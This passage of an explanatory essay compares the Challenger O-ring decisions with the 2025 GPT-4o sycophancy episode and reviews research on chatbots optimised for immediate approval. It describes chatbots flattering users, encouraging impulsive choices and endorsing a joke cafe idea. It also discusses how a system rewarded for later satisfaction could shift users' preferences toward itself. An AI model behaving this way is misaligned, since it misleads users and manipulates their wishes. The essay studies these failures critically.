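Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch" and got through the problems without learning the method. The tutoring version largely prevented the loss, but anyone judging by practice scores alone would still have wrongly expected those pupils to do far better in the exam than pupils with only a textbook.

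The harm appeared as soon as the practice ended, so a developer could detect it without waiting months, by looking one step beyond the task that the chatbot helped with. To remedy it, the researchers wrote better instructions for the same underlying model and did not retrain it on exam results.

An experiment with American undergraduates had a more positive result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked students to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without ordinary AI tools. Students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without it, enough to move an average student above about 61% of the others. The gain lasted at least a week, though the quality of essays they wrote without AI changed little.

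The task may explain why this result differs from the Turkish one. Someone reading about a new subject can learn from a clear explanation, but a pupil practising algebra has to work through the problems. The students' ages and the content of the tests also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Longer trials of tutoring systems have also found benefits. *One Click Away* (2026) describes a two-year experiment in 18 Tennessee middle schools with Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy that coached pupils without giving them answers. Pupils assigned to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in mathematics over a school year. Khan Academy's practice exercises alone bring similar gains, so the chatbot may have added little.

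Chung and colleagues' *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a trial in Taipei of an AI tutor that also chose which problem a student should try next. Over a five-month programming course at ten high schools, 770 students either followed a fixed sequence of problems or got problems that an algorithm had matched to their progress. Students with matched problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How personalized AI tutors can help students learn*, the researchers stress that both groups used the same chatbot. The trial is therefore evidence for a better sequence of problems, but it did not test whether students learn more with a chatbot than without one. The Hechinger Report adds that the students were volunteers and many were highly motivated, so pupils who struggle at school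 might benefit less.

### What the trials leave out

These trials establish that a chatbot can please people, or help them with a task, without benefiting them later, but not that short-horizon training is to blame. Cheng, Ibrahim, Kirk and their colleagues set the chatbots' behaviour themselves, as Bastani and colleagues did with their instructions for the tutoring version. They measured how this behaviour affects users, which does not explain why commercial models behave as they do.

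Some evidence does point to training. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot gave worse advice after training on immediate ratings, and people in these trials preferred the sort of answer that could mislead them. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking, by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. But a company might also make its chatbot warmer on purpose, because customers ask for it or a rival's chatbot is friendlier.

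The short horizon may not have been the main problem in the Turkish school. An engineer who asks for the solution to an equation usually needs the solution, and will be as pleased with it next month as today, whereas a pupil who asks the same question may need to work it out alone. Training a model on a longer horizon would lead it to treat them differently only if it could tell them apart.

None of these trials directly tested whether short-horizon training harms users. A direct test would train two copies of a chatbot on the same conversations, one with ratings users gave at the end of each conversation and the other with ratings the same users gave some weeks later. Researchers would then randomly assign new users to the two copies and follow them for several months. Until someone runs such a test, the link from short-horizon training to harm in users' lives has to be inferred by combining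 experiments on models with separate experiments on people.

### Two proposals

Denton and colleagues call the reliance on immediate preferences "alignment myopia" and want developers to consider effects over days, months and years. They group these effects into four areas: thinking and learning, relationships, emotions, and people's sense of identity and control over their lives. For thinking and learning, they cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise.

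Denton and colleagues also warn against copying recommender systems, whose designers moved from counting clicks to counting returning users, which is still a proxy for benefit. They propose balancing several goals at once, such as immediate usefulness and the user's ability to manage without the chatbot. Developers would also need better ways to turn findings about users into training data and tests. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test a training method.

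A narrower proposal, in *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), would leave the ordinary chatbot as it is but ask each company to offer an optional mode that it trains and tests for long-term well-being. The user would choose whether the chatbot acts as a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks a problem through, or a "coach" that challenges the user. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

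Their example is a person who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer once. After several weeks of such answers, the person may have put off facing the truth, but no single answer looks bad enough for a rater to mark it down. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to train a model to do better, from cheapest to most expensive:

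- Score each answer for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or see another person's point of view.
- Train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out, and use its predictions as rewards along the way.
- Ask users later how things went, and prefer whole conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity.

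The first method relies on surrogates for well-being, such as feeling understood or being in a better mood. The trials give reason for caution about these, because Kirk and colleagues' warmer chatbots improved both on average but didn't change emotional health. The second method needs a good forecast, like the potential function in reward shaping. The third uses hindsight feedback with real consequences, which takes weeks to collect.

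Some critics would change the product rather than the training, because a company can alter instructions and menus much faster than it can retrain a model. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval will keep counteracting these changes, and that the company may gradually weaken them. The Turkish trial supports the critics, since careful instructions removed most of the harm. But it covered only four sessions on fixed material, and a pupil at home can open an ordinary chatbot instead.

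### Measuring whether people are better off

Both proposals depend on measuring well-being, which is noisy. They face the credit-assignment problem again, this time over a person's whole life. A chatbot is one influence among many, and a new job or an illness can easily outweigh it. Denton and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to trace a change in someone's life to a particular behaviour of the model.

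Noise is less of an obstacle when comparing two versions of a chatbot. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each group to reliably detect a difference of d standard deviations. That means 400 people per group for Ibrahim and colleagues' difference of 0.2, and 6,400 per group for a difference of 0.05, which a company with millions of users could recruit without much trouble. Anderson and colleagues note that suitable questionnaires already exist, including the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

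But such a trial produces one result for each version, while ordinary training uses a separate reward for every answer or conversation. Developers can't tell from a life-satisfaction score in June which sentence in April was a mistake. For training, they would probably have to ask users narrower questions, such as whether they regret a decision they discussed with the chatbot.

People who answer follow-up questions may also differ from those who don't. About 95% of Luettgau and colleagues' participants returned for the second session, but they had signed up for a study. Ordinary users who had a bad experience might ignore a message from the company responsible for it. Pressing them for answers, or tracking their lives in other ways, would put their privacy at risk. Anderson and colleagues want follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little as possible. They add that companies already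 optimise for engagement without checking how this affects users' lives. This is a good reason not to consider the present method neutral, but it doesn't make the new measurements more accurate.

### Who decides what is good for the user

A chatbot that withholds what people ask for because something else would be better for them can be accused of paternalism. The people who choose its training goals may have particular ideas about a good life, so someone who wants comfort after a funeral might get a lesson in resilience. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that standards of well-being differ between cultures. They don't want developers to replace users' immediate preferences with one fixed idea of welfare, and they ask developers to state whose welfare they are pursuing and according to which values.

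Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism mainly by arguing that nobody would have to use the well-being mode, and that anyone who did could leave it or reject its advice. People already pay sports coaches to make them do exercises they would rather skip, and few would call that paternalism. The researchers concede that a company can still steer people through default settings and the names it gives each mode, and they want independent checks on both.

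Letting users choose also has a drawback, because the people who would gain most from disagreement may be the least likely to ask for it. Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the sycophantic chatbot, but this was itself a myopic evaluation, made after a short conversation with each kind. Kirk and colleagues found that people came to like the colder versions more over the month, so a company could let users try a mode for several weeks before asking them to choose. Some would still prefer flattery, and keeping the mode optional means accepting that preference rather than overruling it.

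### When the user's wishes change

In 2024 Micah Carroll and colleagues objected that a system rewarded for users' later satisfaction can earn more reward by changing what users want, even if the company measures satisfaction perfectly. Suppose a lonely user hopes to spend more evenings with friends. A chatbot could encourage this, or gradually accustom the user to spending evenings with it instead. The table gives invented scores out of ten for how the user would judge each outcome.

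| Outcome after six months | By the user's present wishes | By the user's wishes in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings with friends | 8 | 7 |
| Evenings with the chatbot | 3 | 9 |

If the reward is the user's satisfaction after six months, the second outcome earns a higher reward, even though the user would reject it today. Measuring regret instead is no safer, because someone whose tastes have changed may not regret the change. Ratings at the end of a conversation don't reward the chatbot for satisfaction months later, so a longer horizon adds an incentive to change the user's tastes.

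In the trial of friendly chatbots, people were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future after a month with the warmer versions, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. Nobody had trained the model to produce this change, so the result doesn't show that a system would learn to exploit this effect.

One reply is to judge the chatbot by the goals that users state at the start. Anderson and colleagues want it to justify its disagreements by those goals, while leaving users free to revise them. In the example, the chatbot would have to help with the evenings out. But people's wishes also change for good reasons. Someone who takes up running reluctantly, on a doctor's advice, may come to love it, and judging the chatbot by the original wish would count this as a failure. Requiring approval from both the person's earlier and later selves would block the evenings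 with the chatbot, but it could also block the running.

Developers can avoid the difficulty when they have a test that doesn't depend on the user's tastes. For example, a pupil who has come to love a chatbot gets no extra marks for that in an exam taken without it. There is no comparable test of whether a chatbot has improved a user's friendships or life.

Companies could also use later satisfaction only to check a finished model. Anderson and colleagues suggest starting this way, and training on follow-ups only where researchers have validated them. Training would then not reward the chatbot for changing what people want. Choosing between finished versions could still favour one that changes what people want, as selection did among Krueger and colleagues' news recommenders.

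## Two case reports: the space shuttle's O-rings and the GPT-4o update

Good recent results can persuade an organisation to go ahead even when its own staff have noticed that something is wrong. NASA launched the shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 after 24 safe flights, although engineers had been finding damaged seals in the shuttle's booster rockets since 1981. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven crew members died. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because test users liked it, although some of the company's own testers thought it behaved oddly.

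### A seal with an unreliable backup

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's boosters in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first, and putty kept hot gas away from both. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA's selection board cared most about cost, particularly costs early in the programme, when it chose Thiokol in 1973. Thiokol ranked last of four bidders on design, development and verification, but its bid was the cheapest.

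In 1977 engineers filled a rocket case with water under pressure and found that the joint bent open, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Marshall's engineers warned in a 1978 memo that hot gas could leak and cause a catastrophic failure. They sent a second memo in 1979, and the commission found no reply to it.

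By December 1982, Marshall's managers had accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

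### How the limit moved

Nobody had designed the O-rings to touch hot gas, so at first any erosion was a fault. The table shows how the response changed.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | How managers responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | A main ring had lost 0.053 inches | Nobody raised it at the review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Main rings in two joints had eroded | They accepted it, because the calculated maximum was 0.090 inches and a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in a laboratory |
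| January 1985 | Gas had passed main rings, and heat had reached a backup ring for the first time | Thiokol called this "not desirable but acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A main ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had lost 0.032 | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each later flight |

The margin in 1984 was 0.005 inches, and a year later the damage was almost twice the supposed maximum of 0.090 inches. Managers explained that the maximum assumed the main ring sealed. They thought this ring had been faulty from the start and that the leak test before launch had missed the fault.

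In that test, technicians pumped air between the two rings. At low pressure, the putty could hide a bad seal, so NASA raised the pressure. But the stronger blast made holes in the putty, and hot gas later came through them in a narrow jet and burned the rings. In the commission's list, one of the first nine flights had damage in the joints between segments. After NASA raised the test pressure for those joints, six of the next 15 flights had such damage. In the nozzle joint, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the pressure went up. A Thiokol manager had connected the test with the damage by April 1984.

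The high-pressure test gave immediate reassurance and probably caused harm later, much like skipped maintenance. But it also caught faulty seals that a low-pressure test would miss, so going back to low pressure wasn't clearly safer.

A launch constraint was supposed to stop flights until engineers had solved a problem or could justify flying with it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed one for the O-rings in July 1985 and waived it for the next six flights. In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Thiokol's Brian Russell requested closure of the O-ring problem while his colleagues were still trying to fix it, and he told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it."

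Five days before Challenger's launch, staff marked the O-ring problem as closed in Marshall's tracking system, which Mulloy called an error. As a result, nobody raised the constraint at Challenger's review. A short list of open problems is a proxy for a safe shuttle, but closing an entry shortens the list even if nobody has repaired the joint.

Thiokol had set up a task force in August 1985 and drawn up 43 possible designs for the joints between segments, but some of the lasting solutions would take years. Robert Ebeling, a manager there, began an October report on the task force's delays with the word "HELP!" He thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals, but told the commission he hadn't said so to the right people.

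### The flights that managers left out

The night before the launch was unusually cold. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the joint temperature on the coldest earlier flight. Their managers reversed the recommendation, and the joints were at about 31°F when Challenger took off. The officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or the engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

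That night, managers compared the temperatures of flights that had O-ring damage. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. The commission later added the flights without damage to the comparison.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage between segments |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

The undamaged flights reveal the pattern because all of them were warm. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

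This comparison makes the danger look a little more obvious than it was, because it leaves out the nozzle joints, which had trouble on many warm flights. With them included, ten of the 20 warm flights had trouble, and the pattern could arise by chance about one time in 11. All four cold flights also came after NASA had raised the leak-test pressure. Among the 15 flights with the higher pressure, joints between segments were damaged on all four cold flights and two of the 11 warm ones. That would happen by chance about one time in 90, so the leak test doesn't account for the pattern.

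Thiokol also had evidence that didn't depend on counting flights. In early 1985 its engineers squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then moved the plates apart, as the joint would open at ignition. In the rocket, the ring would have only a fraction of a second to regain contact. In the test, it kept contact at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F still hadn't regained it after ten minutes.

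Anyone with the flight list could have made the fuller comparison that evening, without waiting for later results. The fault was therefore in how managers analysed past flights, and a longer horizon alone would not have corrected it.

### What a safe return proves

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman criticised the use of earlier flights as proof of safety. Officials had noted that erosion on the January 1985 flight went only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in tests, and called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its builders did not intend the beam to crack.

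NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttle's record of 24 safe flights could hardly settle the disagreement. If the engineers were right, the chance of such a record was 0.99²⁴, or 79%, and if the managers were right, it was almost 100%. Near failures were much more informative, but managers had learned to accept them.

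Feynman found a similar loosening in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. The original rule seems to have required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice as long as NASA would allow in use. When cracks appeared in some turbine blades, NASA set the blades' limit at 1,375 seconds, the shortest running time after which engineers had found a crack. Officials then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke. All three main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. An organisation can therefore loosen its standards without a disaster, but by Feynman's argument the engines' success does not show that the looser rule was safe.

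### Misconduct or honest mistake

The commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time". In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) called this process the normalisation of deviance. People in an organisation depart from their own standards, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard.

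In the archives, Vaughan found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedures. She had expected misconduct because the commission's report had suggested to her that "amoral, calculating managers" had ignored the danger, she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Engineers could examine the O-rings only after a flight. When they found damage, they looked for the cause, made a change and flew again. The changes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

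On the first reading, more scrupulous managers could have prevented the accident, whereas on Vaughan's they might well have made the same decisions. Some of the testimony supports her. The official who signed the 1983 waiver told the commission that people in the programme thought the boosters were among their smallest worries. Other evidence is harder to excuse. After the January 1985 flight, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis that named cold as a factor, and Mulloy took it to an intermediate review. But NASA's top-level review received one page that didn't mention temperature. That could be concealment, or just how people summarise a problem they sincerely consider minor.

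Vaughan also gives weight to other causes. According to a US health agency's summary of the book, she found that knowledge was scattered among groups that tended towards secrecy, and that staff explained away unwelcome test results. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* recounts that before the book appeared, many social scientists blamed groupthink, in which a close group suppresses doubts and dismisses outsiders. These explanations overlap, and evidence from one accident isn't enough to distinguish between them.

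In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after a piece of foam from the fuel tank damaged its wing. Vaughan joined the investigation board, whose report echoed the findings on Challenger. A second accident 17 years later makes it less likely that a few reckless individuals caused the first.

### Five days in April 2025

OpenAI described its mistake in unusual detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was too eager to please, for example by encouraging anger and impulsive decisions. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

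OpenAI trains its chatbots with several rewards at once, including rewards for answers that are correct, safe and well liked. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data.

The finished model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. The company launched the update because of the positive user results, and later said this was "the wrong call".

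*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a more critical account. OpenAI had compared several candidate versions, and four employees said that users of the winner, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back each day. OpenAI says that hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a discussion channel about that problem. If they are right, OpenAI had a specific warning and gave it less weight than the numbers.

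### Two explanations

In the week of the rollback, OpenAI gave a plainly short-horizon explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company blamed its focus on "short-term feedback" and said it had not fully considered how people's interactions with the chatbot change over time.

In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but it thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer agreement.

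An example with invented numbers illustrates how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering answer 0.40 higher. One change gives those ratings 20% of the total weight. A second change reduces the candid answer's lead under the main reward from 0.20 to 0.08.

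| Changes made | Candid answer's lead in total reward |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Thumbs only | 0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08 |
| Second change only | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.08 − 0.2 × 0.40 = −0.016 |

A developer who tested either change alone would find that training still favoured candour, but with both changes it favours flattery. The remedy in this example is to test the changes together or to give users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings less weight, and neither requires a longer optimisation horizon.

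The public reaction is another reason to doubt that the short horizon was the whole problem. Users complained about the flattery almost immediately. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. An informed rater could have marked that answer down immediately. HH also did better on daily return, which covers a longer period than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so rewarding OpenAI's developers for return visits would have encouraged them to release it.

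Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, which dated from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI kept the March version to preserve the model's improvements in mathematics, science and programming. If HH was only slightly more flattering than the version before it, comparing the two would have made the problem look small. NASA's reviewers made a similar comparison when they checked new O-ring damage against earlier damage instead of the original design.

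### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give expert testers more influence and to let some volunteers try new versions early. In its first explanation, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight, but the six process changes in its second explanation do not include this.

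There is reasonable evidence that OpenAI now measures sycophancy and has reduced it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it listed less sycophancy among the model's main improvements. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* (October 2026) repeats the company's figures. In targeted tests, sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. Early measurements from real use showed a fall of 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI made these measurements itself. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of the promised remedies.

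OpenAI later added tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot, and its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October reduced poor responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. A psychiatrist at Stanford told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release. This resembles the promised early trials, although business partners may notice different faults from people seeking personal advice.

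Outside evidence from late 2026 is mixed and mostly informal. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes a study from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M University in which chatbots repeated obvious falsehoods after enough pushback from a user. The University of Cincinnati says AI companies have made substantial changes since then. Some users still complain that ChatGPT flatters everyone, but a journalist who ran five tests for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* came to a different conclusion.

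It is harder to tell whether long-term satisfaction now counts for more. OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do. It also said it tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning showed that ChatGPT was useful. But HH had done well on return visits too. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI could pursue that goal by making ChatGPT more useful, but the goal also gave it a reason to restore some of the warmth it had removed.

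Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. Some of them protested that its successor was colder. They had used GPT-4o for months by then, so their loyalty was not just a first impression. That loyalty does not show that the model was good for them, but a measure of long-term satisfaction would have counted it in GPT-4o's favour.

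### The three faults in each case

Both organisations had trouble tracing results to causes. Cold, the leak test and the fit of each joint affected the O-rings, and NASA could not repeat a flight with only one of them changed. OpenAI could have retrained its model with one change removed at a time. In its May explanation, OpenAI named several changes that may have contributed but did not say how much each mattered.

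The role of immediate reward is easier to document at OpenAI, which used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Liang and colleagues' experiment with shopping chatbots is better evidence than the GPT-4o update that immediate ratings can cause bad advice, because it compared copies of a model trained with different feedback. At NASA, launching on time brought an immediate benefit, while developing a new joint would have taken much longer. But if Vaughan is right, managers did not think they were trading safety for the schedule, so a bonus for long-term safety might not have changed their minds.

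Both organisations looked beyond individual decisions to some extent. OpenAI tested many changes separately and also tested the combined model, but it missed the problem because its small and probably brief A/B test measured only what users liked. NASA's reviewers looked at earlier flights each time, but they mistakenly treated past damage as a reason to expect that the next damage would be tolerable.

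Hindsight also makes both cases harder to judge, because investigators read old memos knowing which warning would turn out to be right, while managers at the time had many others to consider. Nor can anyone observe what would have happened if NASA had grounded the shuttle in 1985, or if OpenAI had trained the same model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. People investigate decisions that end badly far more often than identical decisions that end well. To estimate how often accepting a known fault leads to harm, researchers would have to include cases in which nothing went wrong, such as the cracked turbine blades.
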